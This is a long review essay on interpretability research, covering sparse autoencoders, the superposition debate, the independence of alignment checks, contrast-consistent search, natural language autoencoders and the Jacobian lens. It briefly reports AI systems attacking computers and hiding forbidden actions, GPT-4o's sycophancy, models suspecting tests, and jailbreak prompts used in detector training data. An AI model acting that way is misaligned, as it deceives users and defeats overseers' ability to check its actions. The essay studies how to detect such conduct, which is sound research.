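Two papers started the boom in autumn 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and one by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's researchers extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. When they rated how well they could explain the model's neurons, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, so a method that produced recognisable concepts looked like a major advance.

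The next year, labs raced to build better SAEs. Google DeepMind published new designs in April and July 2024, and OpenAI published one in June. Both groups reported a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In May, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. A similar collection for Meta's Llama models came out in October.

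This race resembled the one in metric learning, except that researchers there had correct answers to check against, and nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work mostly relied instead on measures such as reconstruction loss, which are easy to improve, but improving them doesn't necessarily mean understanding the model better.

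Some researchers saw a problem at the time. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) warned that SAEs did poorly even at copying a model's activity, the task they are trained to do. Replacing the activity with an SAE's copy usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, which hides the fact that the same increase in prediction error matters much more for a good model than for a poor one.

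Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs, largely agreed and criticised another popular measure, "loss recovered". It compares the damage from inserting an SAE with the damage from deleting the activity altogether:

recovered = (L(deleted) − L(SAE)) / (L(deleted) − L(original))

where L is the model's prediction error. With invented values of 12 for deletion, 2.5 with the SAE and 2 for the original model, the SAE recovers 95%. That sounds nearly perfect, but only because deleting the activity does so much damage. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied to Bushnaq that researchers just didn't know how to evaluate the quality of an SAE.

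### The tests of 2025

In January 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random parameters. The features still received plausible descriptions, and automated interpretability scores did not clearly distinguish them from the features of trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for running many tests at once.

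The results from random models show that a sensible-looking feature is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. Even an untrained network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. The results do not show that features in trained models are meaningless, and Smith and colleagues still think SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce.

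In AxBench, a benchmark also published that January, Wu and colleagues tested two practical uses: steering models towards chosen concepts and detecting those concepts in text. Writing an instruction in the prompt steered models better than any method that altered their internal activity. For detection, it was hard to beat taking the difference between a model's average internal activity on texts with the concept and its average on texts without it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

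The broadest comparison came in February. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. An ordinary linear probe calculates

score = w · a + b

with weights w chosen to separate the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses a small number of features from f in place of the whole of a. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two kinds of example. They hoped that a few meaningful features would be less likely to latch onto accidental patterns.

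Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, and then gained access to SAE probes as well. For each task, the practitioner picked the method that did best on validation data, and the researchers scored that choice on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. If the researchers had instead used the test scores to choose the best of many SAE probes, they might have concluded that SAEs were ahead.

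They then made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" answers from 5% to 95%, and made up to half of the training labels wrong. None of this gave SAEs a meaningful average advantage. They also changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating the text into another language. On these tasks, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

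Anthropic researchers had previously found that SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting biological misuse when each probe was given the highest value that every feature reached anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues could match that kind of advantage by letting the baseline use the whole prompt too. As in metric learning, part of the new method's lead had come from comparing it with an old method that researchers had set up less carefully.

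### Harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues reported their own test in March 2025. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and might favour SAEs, so they tried to detect harmful requests from users. The hard part was recognising harm in kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training.

They started with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, such as telling the model to play a character on a television show. They also made harmless prompts from some harmful text by changing the task, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The resulting training set had 4,046 examples. For the final test, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data. One new harmless task was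 to repeat the text in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With around 20 features, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. This was the opposite of what they had expected.

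The researchers suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on real chatbot conversations. Extra training on such conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activity instead of the original. This probe lost only about 0.001 on the training data but between 0.04 and 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had discarded information that mattered little on the training data but more on unfamiliar prompts.

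Smith and colleagues noted that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. One failure could also mean that they had picked an unsuitable task. They found the result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. They were persuaded because other groups had also failed when they used SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, while most of the successes involved niche or artificial tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where SAEs clearly win. In the same post, they announced that they were giving SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

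Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both Google DeepMind's study and the one by Kantamneni's group, so the two studies were not entirely independent. Their involvement also makes the negative results harder to dismiss as the work of hostile critics, since Rajamanoharan had led development of both of Google DeepMind's new SAE designs in 2024.

That month, Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, which addressed the problem with the old score by measuring more than 200 SAEs in several ways. They found that gains on the usual metrics did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. A design called the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly worse on the old metrics but kept concepts separate much better. Despite their doubts, Smith and colleagues called this design an optimistic sign because it made substantial progress on feature absorption with a fairly small change to the loss.

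### Could researchers have run these tests in 2023?

Google DeepMind's team later said that its first six months of work on SAEs had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful, and blamed its choice of metric. The team had plenty of results in that time, but they showed only which SAEs copied a model's activations more accurately, so the team could not have used them to decide whether to keep working on SAEs.

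The 2025 tests used old statistical methods. Researchers had been training linear probes on neural networks since at least 2016, and by 2023 they were using probes to look for safety-relevant information in language models. But they still lacked good SAEs for capable models. A one-layer transformer probably cannot represent harmful intent well enough for a detector to find it, however good its SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope and its Llama counterpart, which did not exist until the second half of 2024. Doing the same study earlier would have required training the SAEs first, at considerable expense.

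So the full study could hardly have appeared in late 2023, but a smaller one could have. Cunningham and colleagues had SAEs for small language models, and a few dozen easy tasks, such as recognising a topic or a language, would have been enough to start with. The first negative results on practical tasks came before 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of two from 2024. One group found that SAE features were worse than neurons at separating geographical facts, and another found them less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

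A poor result in 2023 would not have settled much, because SAEs were new and supporters could reasonably have replied that better ones would do better. Smith and colleagues say that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. But an early probing test would have been valuable as a second score. If researchers had run it on each new design during 2024, they would have seen whether reconstructing activations more accurately made SAEs more useful, and they might have noticed the mismatch about a year sooner.

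The delay therefore came mostly from choosing the wrong test. Kantamneni and colleagues published their results about six months after the free SAEs became available, and Google DeepMind's team acted on its own results immediately.

### The case for SAEs

An SAE can reveal something nobody thought to look for, while a linear probe finds only what somebody has labelled. In the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could score well by relying on punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. The linear probe benefited from the cleaner data, so the published scores somewhat understate how much SAEs contributed.

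Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs can reveal such flaws but found that simpler methods could too. For example, researchers can run a linear probe over a large amount of ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues think this would probably have worked for them as well, given more time, though they aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with probes alone.

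SAEs have a similar advantage in auditing, where the auditor doesn't know in advance what is wrong with the model. For example, Anthropic's researchers used SAE features to notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was responding increasingly strongly to fake or fictional material. A linear probe could have measured this too, but only after someone had guessed it was worth measuring.

Another defence is that basic science needs time. Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and is therefore reluctant to dismiss any field. Potts argues that engineers who do without theories now will still want somebody to be developing them. However, Potts could not point to a success story in safety, and gives the example of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that became extremely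 sycophantic in 2025. People found that problem by watching the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, apparently without analysing its internal mechanisms. Potts thinks someone responsible for judging a model's risks should rely mainly on massive adversarial testing for now, while also making a serious long-term investment in interpretability.

This is a good reason for some researchers to keep studying SAEs, but a much weaker one for hundreds of people to keep improving reconstruction scores. Smith and colleagues agree that future work on SAEs is valuable. They want researchers to start with a known flaw, find its cause, change the SAE and check that the flaw has shrunk.

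### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic kept its older agenda for longer. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components work together. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

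Lindsey mainly cited new needs. Models had become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people could catch less by reading it. AI systems had also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better, for example with the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

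Google DeepMind's team changed course after SAEs lost a direct comparison. Anthropic's team might have shifted towards urgent problems even if SAEs had been doing well, because its models were causing more of them, so its shift can't simply be counted as a delayed acceptance of the 2025 results. But both laboratories moved away from the hope that a good enough dictionary of features would make models broadly understandable, a hope that had justified so much investment in SAEs.

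### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

The probing tests assumed superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to establish it while at OpenAI, as a co-author of the 2020 article that introduced many researchers to superposition. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the early examples and that most neurons are understandable without an SAE.

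One of those examples was a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. A car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

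Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, these versions should have been the most confusing. This is the most direct evidence in the essay, although it comes from an image model and depends on one researcher's judgement of what counts as interpretable.

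Cammarata examined Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these outputs had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. The new figures are preliminary, and they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly one defines a job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one job or several.

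Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November, relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each word. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time. But the comparison passages were random text, which is usually easy to tell apart from passages about a specific topic, such as Colorado. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

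Other researchers responded quickly, and *Media Monitor* lists several of their objections. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that he also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

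Two groups outside Goodfire published new measurements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to inputs that look unrelated, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports part of Cammarata's argument.

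*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours. These results are similar to those for SAEs, but using neurons doesn't require training a second network first.

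The other measurements are less favourable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off experiment on 23 open-weight models. In each of four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. But the number they needed at each word still rose with size, because larger models have so many more neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear description, a person would struggle to follow 286,000 of them for a single word. The post is the group's first on the forum LessWrong, and the group has not yet reported its planned test of Cammarata's 90% figure.

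testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts such results cover. Researchers want interpretability partly to explain what models do in unusual situations, and neurons that behave tidily on ordinary text may not do so there.

Some of the disagreement may disappear once people specify where they expect superposition. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared store of information called the residual stream, while the neurons sit in separate blocks. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons, where overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. Smith and colleagues ran their harmful-intent test on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be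 correct about neurons while the original reason for using SAEs still holds for the residual stream.

The 2025 tests could not have shown that the premise of superposition was false. An SAE might lose to a linear probe because superposition is real and the SAE untangles it badly, or because there was little to untangle. There was direct evidence about neurons, but the 2023 ratings were so poor that they seemed to confirm that neurons were hopeless to interpret, so few people had much reason to ask whether their tools were at fault.

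If Cammarata is right, a mistaken reading of a few examples shaped the field for more than six years, including the whole SAE boom. Even if the hypothesis is wrong or only partly right, researchers relied on those examples throughout that time and hardly rechecked them. Cammarata says nobody ever published a second circuit like the one in the 2020 article.

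## Who can check an alignment result, and how independent are they?

Hardly anyone rechecked the early examples of superposition. One possible reason is that alignment researchers are a small group who train and fund one another and write papers together, so few people are well placed to find a mistake. The available counts only partly support this explanation.

### How concentrated is alignment research?

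A count from September 2025 lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with about 620 full-time staff in total. The largest, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 50. The field is not very concentrated by a standard measure, the sum of the squares of each organisation's share of staff. That sum is about 0.03, the same as if some 30 organisations of equal size employed everyone. The list is rough. It includes one organisation twice, and a member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.

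A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 as AI safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only about 600 of the safety papers had a verified link to any of the safety organisations, training programmes and funders that the project tracked. Such links existed for 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019, and for 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose text was available. The project probably missed about a tenth of the links, which is too few to change the conclusion that most of the field's growth at these conferences has come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations.

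For the co-authorship study *What holds AI safety together?*, two social scientists chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that people in the field treat as its canon, and mapped who had written with whom. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single network, in which a chain of shared papers connects everyone to everyone else. Such networks are common, so this one doesn't show that the field is unusually close-knit. Mark Newman found in 2001 that more than 90% of the roughly 1.5 million authors in a database of biomedical papers belonged to one network.

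Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the network's main connectors, the people who most often lay on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but worked less with outsiders than the leading universities did. Commenters objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had by itself contributed to about 185 papers.

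The three counts disagree because they define safety work differently. The headcount relies on what an organisation calls itself, the conference count on a paper's subject, and the co-authorship study on reputation. In 2025 the conferences accepted 744 safety papers, more than one for each person in the headcount, even though most papers have several authors. Many of those authors must therefore work for employers the headcount leaves out. The co-authorship study started from landmark papers and cross-checked its selection against experts' reading lists, which makes a connected network more likely.

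Concentration may also vary by topic. The conference count includes 657 papers on interpretability but only 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on controlling untrusted models and 5 on model organisms. Much of the work on the last three topics appears in reports and forum posts, which are not in the count. Someone with a new result on jailbreaks can expect hundreds of qualified strangers to read it, but a result on hidden goals may have only a few dozen such readers.

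### What is a second check worth?

Suppose n groups each estimate how well a method works, and each estimate is off by a random error with variance σ². If the errors of any two groups have correlation c, the average of the n estimates has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent checks the n correlated ones are worth:

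m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Checks (n) | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If the errors in ten checks have a correlation of 0.5, the checks are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more checks with the same correlation can't bring the total above 2. An eleventh group that makes different mistakes would add more than another ninety that make the same ones. Agreement between groups doesn't by itself show that their errors are correlated, because ten groups may all find that a method fails simply because it does.

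Researchers can rarely measure c, but they can look for its likely causes, such as shared authors and mentors. A mentor passes on opinions about which experiments are worth running, so two groups with the same mentor may overlook the same problem. In the conference count, MATS led more safety papers (48) than any other tracked organisation, and most of its mentors work at other organisations. Two of the negative studies of sparse autoencoders also had two researchers in common.

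Another is shared funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers, compared with 10 for the next largest philanthropic funder. It is acknowledged in about 5% of all the safety papers but a fifth of those with a verified link to the tracked groups. A funder can create a correlation without influencing anyone's results. If it expects a line of research to succeed, it may fund both the people developing the method and those best able to test it, and turn down a sceptic's proposal to try something else.

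Groups can also rely on the same model. When most experiments on a new training method used the Qwen2.5-Math models, groups with no personal connection made the same mistake. Finally, outside groups may all lack access to a company's closed models, so nobody outside the company can check claims about them.

Some dependence is useful, because people who know a method well are less likely to set it up badly. An outsider who gets a poor result may have misunderstood the instructions, and the inventors can help find out whether that happened. But it is a problem if none of the checks are independent.

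### Can researchers share results too freely?

One remedy for correlated errors might be to have groups talk less. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) examines this with a model in which scientists choose between two methods. The old method is known to succeed half the time. The new one succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often, and each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that it is better. In each round, those who think the new method is better try it, and the rest use the old one, which gives them no evidence about the new one. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update on their own results and their contacts' results.

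Even if the new method is better, the community can fail to settle on it. An unlucky run of results may push everyone's confidence below 50%, after which nobody tries the method again and so nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Bad luck in one laboratory discourages everyone at once when all the scientists see all the results, but when each sees only two neighbours' results, a few are likely to keep trying the method long enough to learn that it is better. In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer connections settled on the better method more often but took longer.

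Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with other settings and found that the benefit appears only when there are few scientists, little data in each round and a very small difference between the methods. If the new method succeeds 50.1% of the time, a test with 1,000 trials will make it look worse than the old one nearly half the time. If it succeeds 55% of the time, that happens in less than one in a thousand tests. When misleading results are rare, keeping scientists apart only slows them down.

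Alignment research might fall within the narrow range for some problems, since only a handful of groups may test a given method and the tests are noisy. But the model describes how a community drops a good method too early. The modeled community has almost no trouble dropping a bad method, because the scientists who use it see it fail. That assumption does not hold in a boom built on a poor proxy, where people can use a method for years without finding out how well it works. A different kind of test would help with that problem, but less communication would not.

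### Contrast-consistent search

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find out what a language model "knows", even when it says something else. This would be extremely useful for catching a model that lies. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no correct answers. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and feeds both to the model. It then trains a linear probe on the model's internal activity to give each statement a probability of being true, by minimising

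loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from giving 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model do.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained accurate. The forum post *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* pointed out that the misleading prompts had significantly affected only that one of the six models, so the experiment was a weak test of robustness.

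More criticism followed in 2023. Scott Emmons pointed out that principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, was 97–98% as effective as CCS on the same pairs of statements, which suggested that CCS's performance came mostly from the pairs and very little from the new loss. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, by Fabien Roger, argued that people had become too excited about the results. Roger had been able to ask Burns and Ye many questions, and he still considered the research direction promising.

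The strongest challenge came that December, when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could answer yes to every question with an even number of letters and no to the rest. When the number is even, p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. When it is odd, the two probabilities swap and the loss is still zero. The same holds for any other way of dividing the questions in two.

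CCS looks only for linear probes, and a model may not represent the number of letters in a way that such a probe can read, so this proof alone does not show that CCS goes wrong in practice. To test that, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its accuracy fell to chance, 50%. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

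In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. They sometimes did so even when the prompt described only her general views. This result matters more for alignment than the one with random words, because a probe meant to detect what a model believes might instead detect the model's prediction of what a person would say.

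In a forum post, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that they had been keen to use CCS but were now more than 95% confident that it was unlikely to help alignment directly. That figure came from a poll of five colleagues who had all seen the same experiments, so it is little more informative than one person's judgement. The experiments are much better evidence. The inventors of CCS were at Berkeley and Peking University, while Farquhar and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and tested one model that the inventors had used and two others, including one of Google DeepMind's own.

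This test came about a year after the first claim. The delay came from thinking of the test rather than running it, since adding a word to a film review is easy and one of the models was public from the start. It probably helped that the critics wanted to use CCS, so they had a reason to look for ways it could fail.

Some researchers kept working on the method afterwards. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changed how the internal activity is prepared before the probe is trained. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the term that Burns and colleagues had added to rule out trivial solutions gave an accuracy of 81–100% on its own. The term requiring probabilities to add up to 1, which was the idea behind the method, gave only 60–70%. Schouten and Bloem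 also derived a version that can be calculated directly, reaches similar accuracy and does not depend on a random starting point. CCS thus ended up as a minor technique for finding a feature that differs between pairs of sentences, rather than a way to see what models believe.

### Natural language autoencoders

The two leading methods of 2026 came with far more help for outsiders. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser V turns the activity a into a short text, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activity from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

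‖a − R(V(a))‖²

To keep the text readable, the researchers start by training both models on summaries of the passages that produced the activity.

One of the clearest successes concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. People could check this hypothesis without relying on the NLA. But when an NLA's description indicates that a model suspects it is being tested, as in the same audit, there is nothing to compare the description with, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that the descriptions often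 contain invented details.

The Anthropic group released its code and ready-made natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open-weight models, and the website Neuronpedia (2026) lets anyone try them in a browser. Chalnev had independently developed nearly the same method, which the Anthropic group learned only while writing its paper. This is good evidence that the basic procedure works. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions were good enough to pick out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activity, which was an early warning about the method.

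By July, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) was questioning whether accurate reconstruction shows that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) developed the objection in October in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A text could contain enough information for the reconstructor to recover the activity while giving a false account of what the activity does, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. The method's inventors had already conceded in the original paper that nothing in the training objective ties the text to the meaning of the activity, so the critics were pursuing a known weakness.

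The objection does not establish how often this happens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed that question in November, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using tests with known answers. In one test, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions of its own internal activity than when it read the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had encoded but could not express in its answers.

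Bazzani and Mossing also tracked the scores during training. All of them improved in the first 100 steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the scores for identifying the period of a book and for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer had fallen. As with sparse autoencoders, better reconstruction did not always make the tool more useful, but this time researchers found out after six months instead of nearly a year and a half. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and similar tools were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

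Mossing also helped invent NLAs, and Bazzani did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, so this was hardly an outside check. It still produced unwelcome results, which suggests that a good test can matter more than the tester's employer. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark, who have no apparent tie to Anthropic, also used NLAs, to describe how a model changes when it is trained to keep a word secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that they recovered the secret word in most cases.

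### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic released the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, with a long paper and a shorter article, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The lens lists words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. To build it, researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activity at one layer affects the activity at the final layer, at the same word and at later ones. They average this over many texts:

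J = average of ∂a(final layer, later word) / ∂a(this layer, this word)

Multiplying the model's current activity by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes every layer represents concepts in the same way.

The long paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), argued that these words reveal a small working memory in which a model does its deliberate reasoning. For example, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but when they replaced the direction for "spider" in the model's activity with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

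Outside researchers began checking the paper before publication. Anthropic had invited outside commentaries, which it published with the paper. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache described several rounds of discussion in May and June, during which the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, received an advance draft and worked with two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, to repeat some of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

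In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda found the evidence for a working memory persuasive but expected the lens to miss some concepts and get others wrong. He considered it about as useful as sparse autoencoders, and useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less so for confirming them. He also reported that the lens took few resources to reproduce, since ten texts worked almost as well as the original 1,000. Someone else rebuilt it on a laptop from the written description, in a project called *JLence*.

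Nanda's group also reported a new finding, that on ambiguous sentences Qwen's lens often showed Chinese phrases such as the one for "what does it mean". The lens can show a concept only if it is a single item in the model's vocabulary, as these phrases happen to be in Qwen's. It might be unable to show the same concept in an English-centred model, so results from this one family of models may not look the same in others.

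Other people soon tested the lens independently. *J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, found that the J-lens did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data did not help. But both models are tiny and date from 2019, and the post notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The failure suggests a limit on where the J-lens is useful, but does not refute it.

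A commenter on Nanda's review ran a further test, with a pass mark set in advance, of whether the lens could detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that used only word frequencies scored 0.690, a gap too small to meet the mark. This comparison with a simple baseline came much sooner than it did for sparse autoencoders, but it appeared in a comment, where few of the lens's users are likely to see it.

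Most of the follow-up work tried to improve the lens or explain it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (August 2026) and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026) studied its mathematics, and the first also proposed a filter that improved most scores. *R-lens* changed the calculation of J to reduce errors that build up across layers, which made the words from early layers clearer except in the smallest models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined the R-lens with further changes and called the result the J++ lens.

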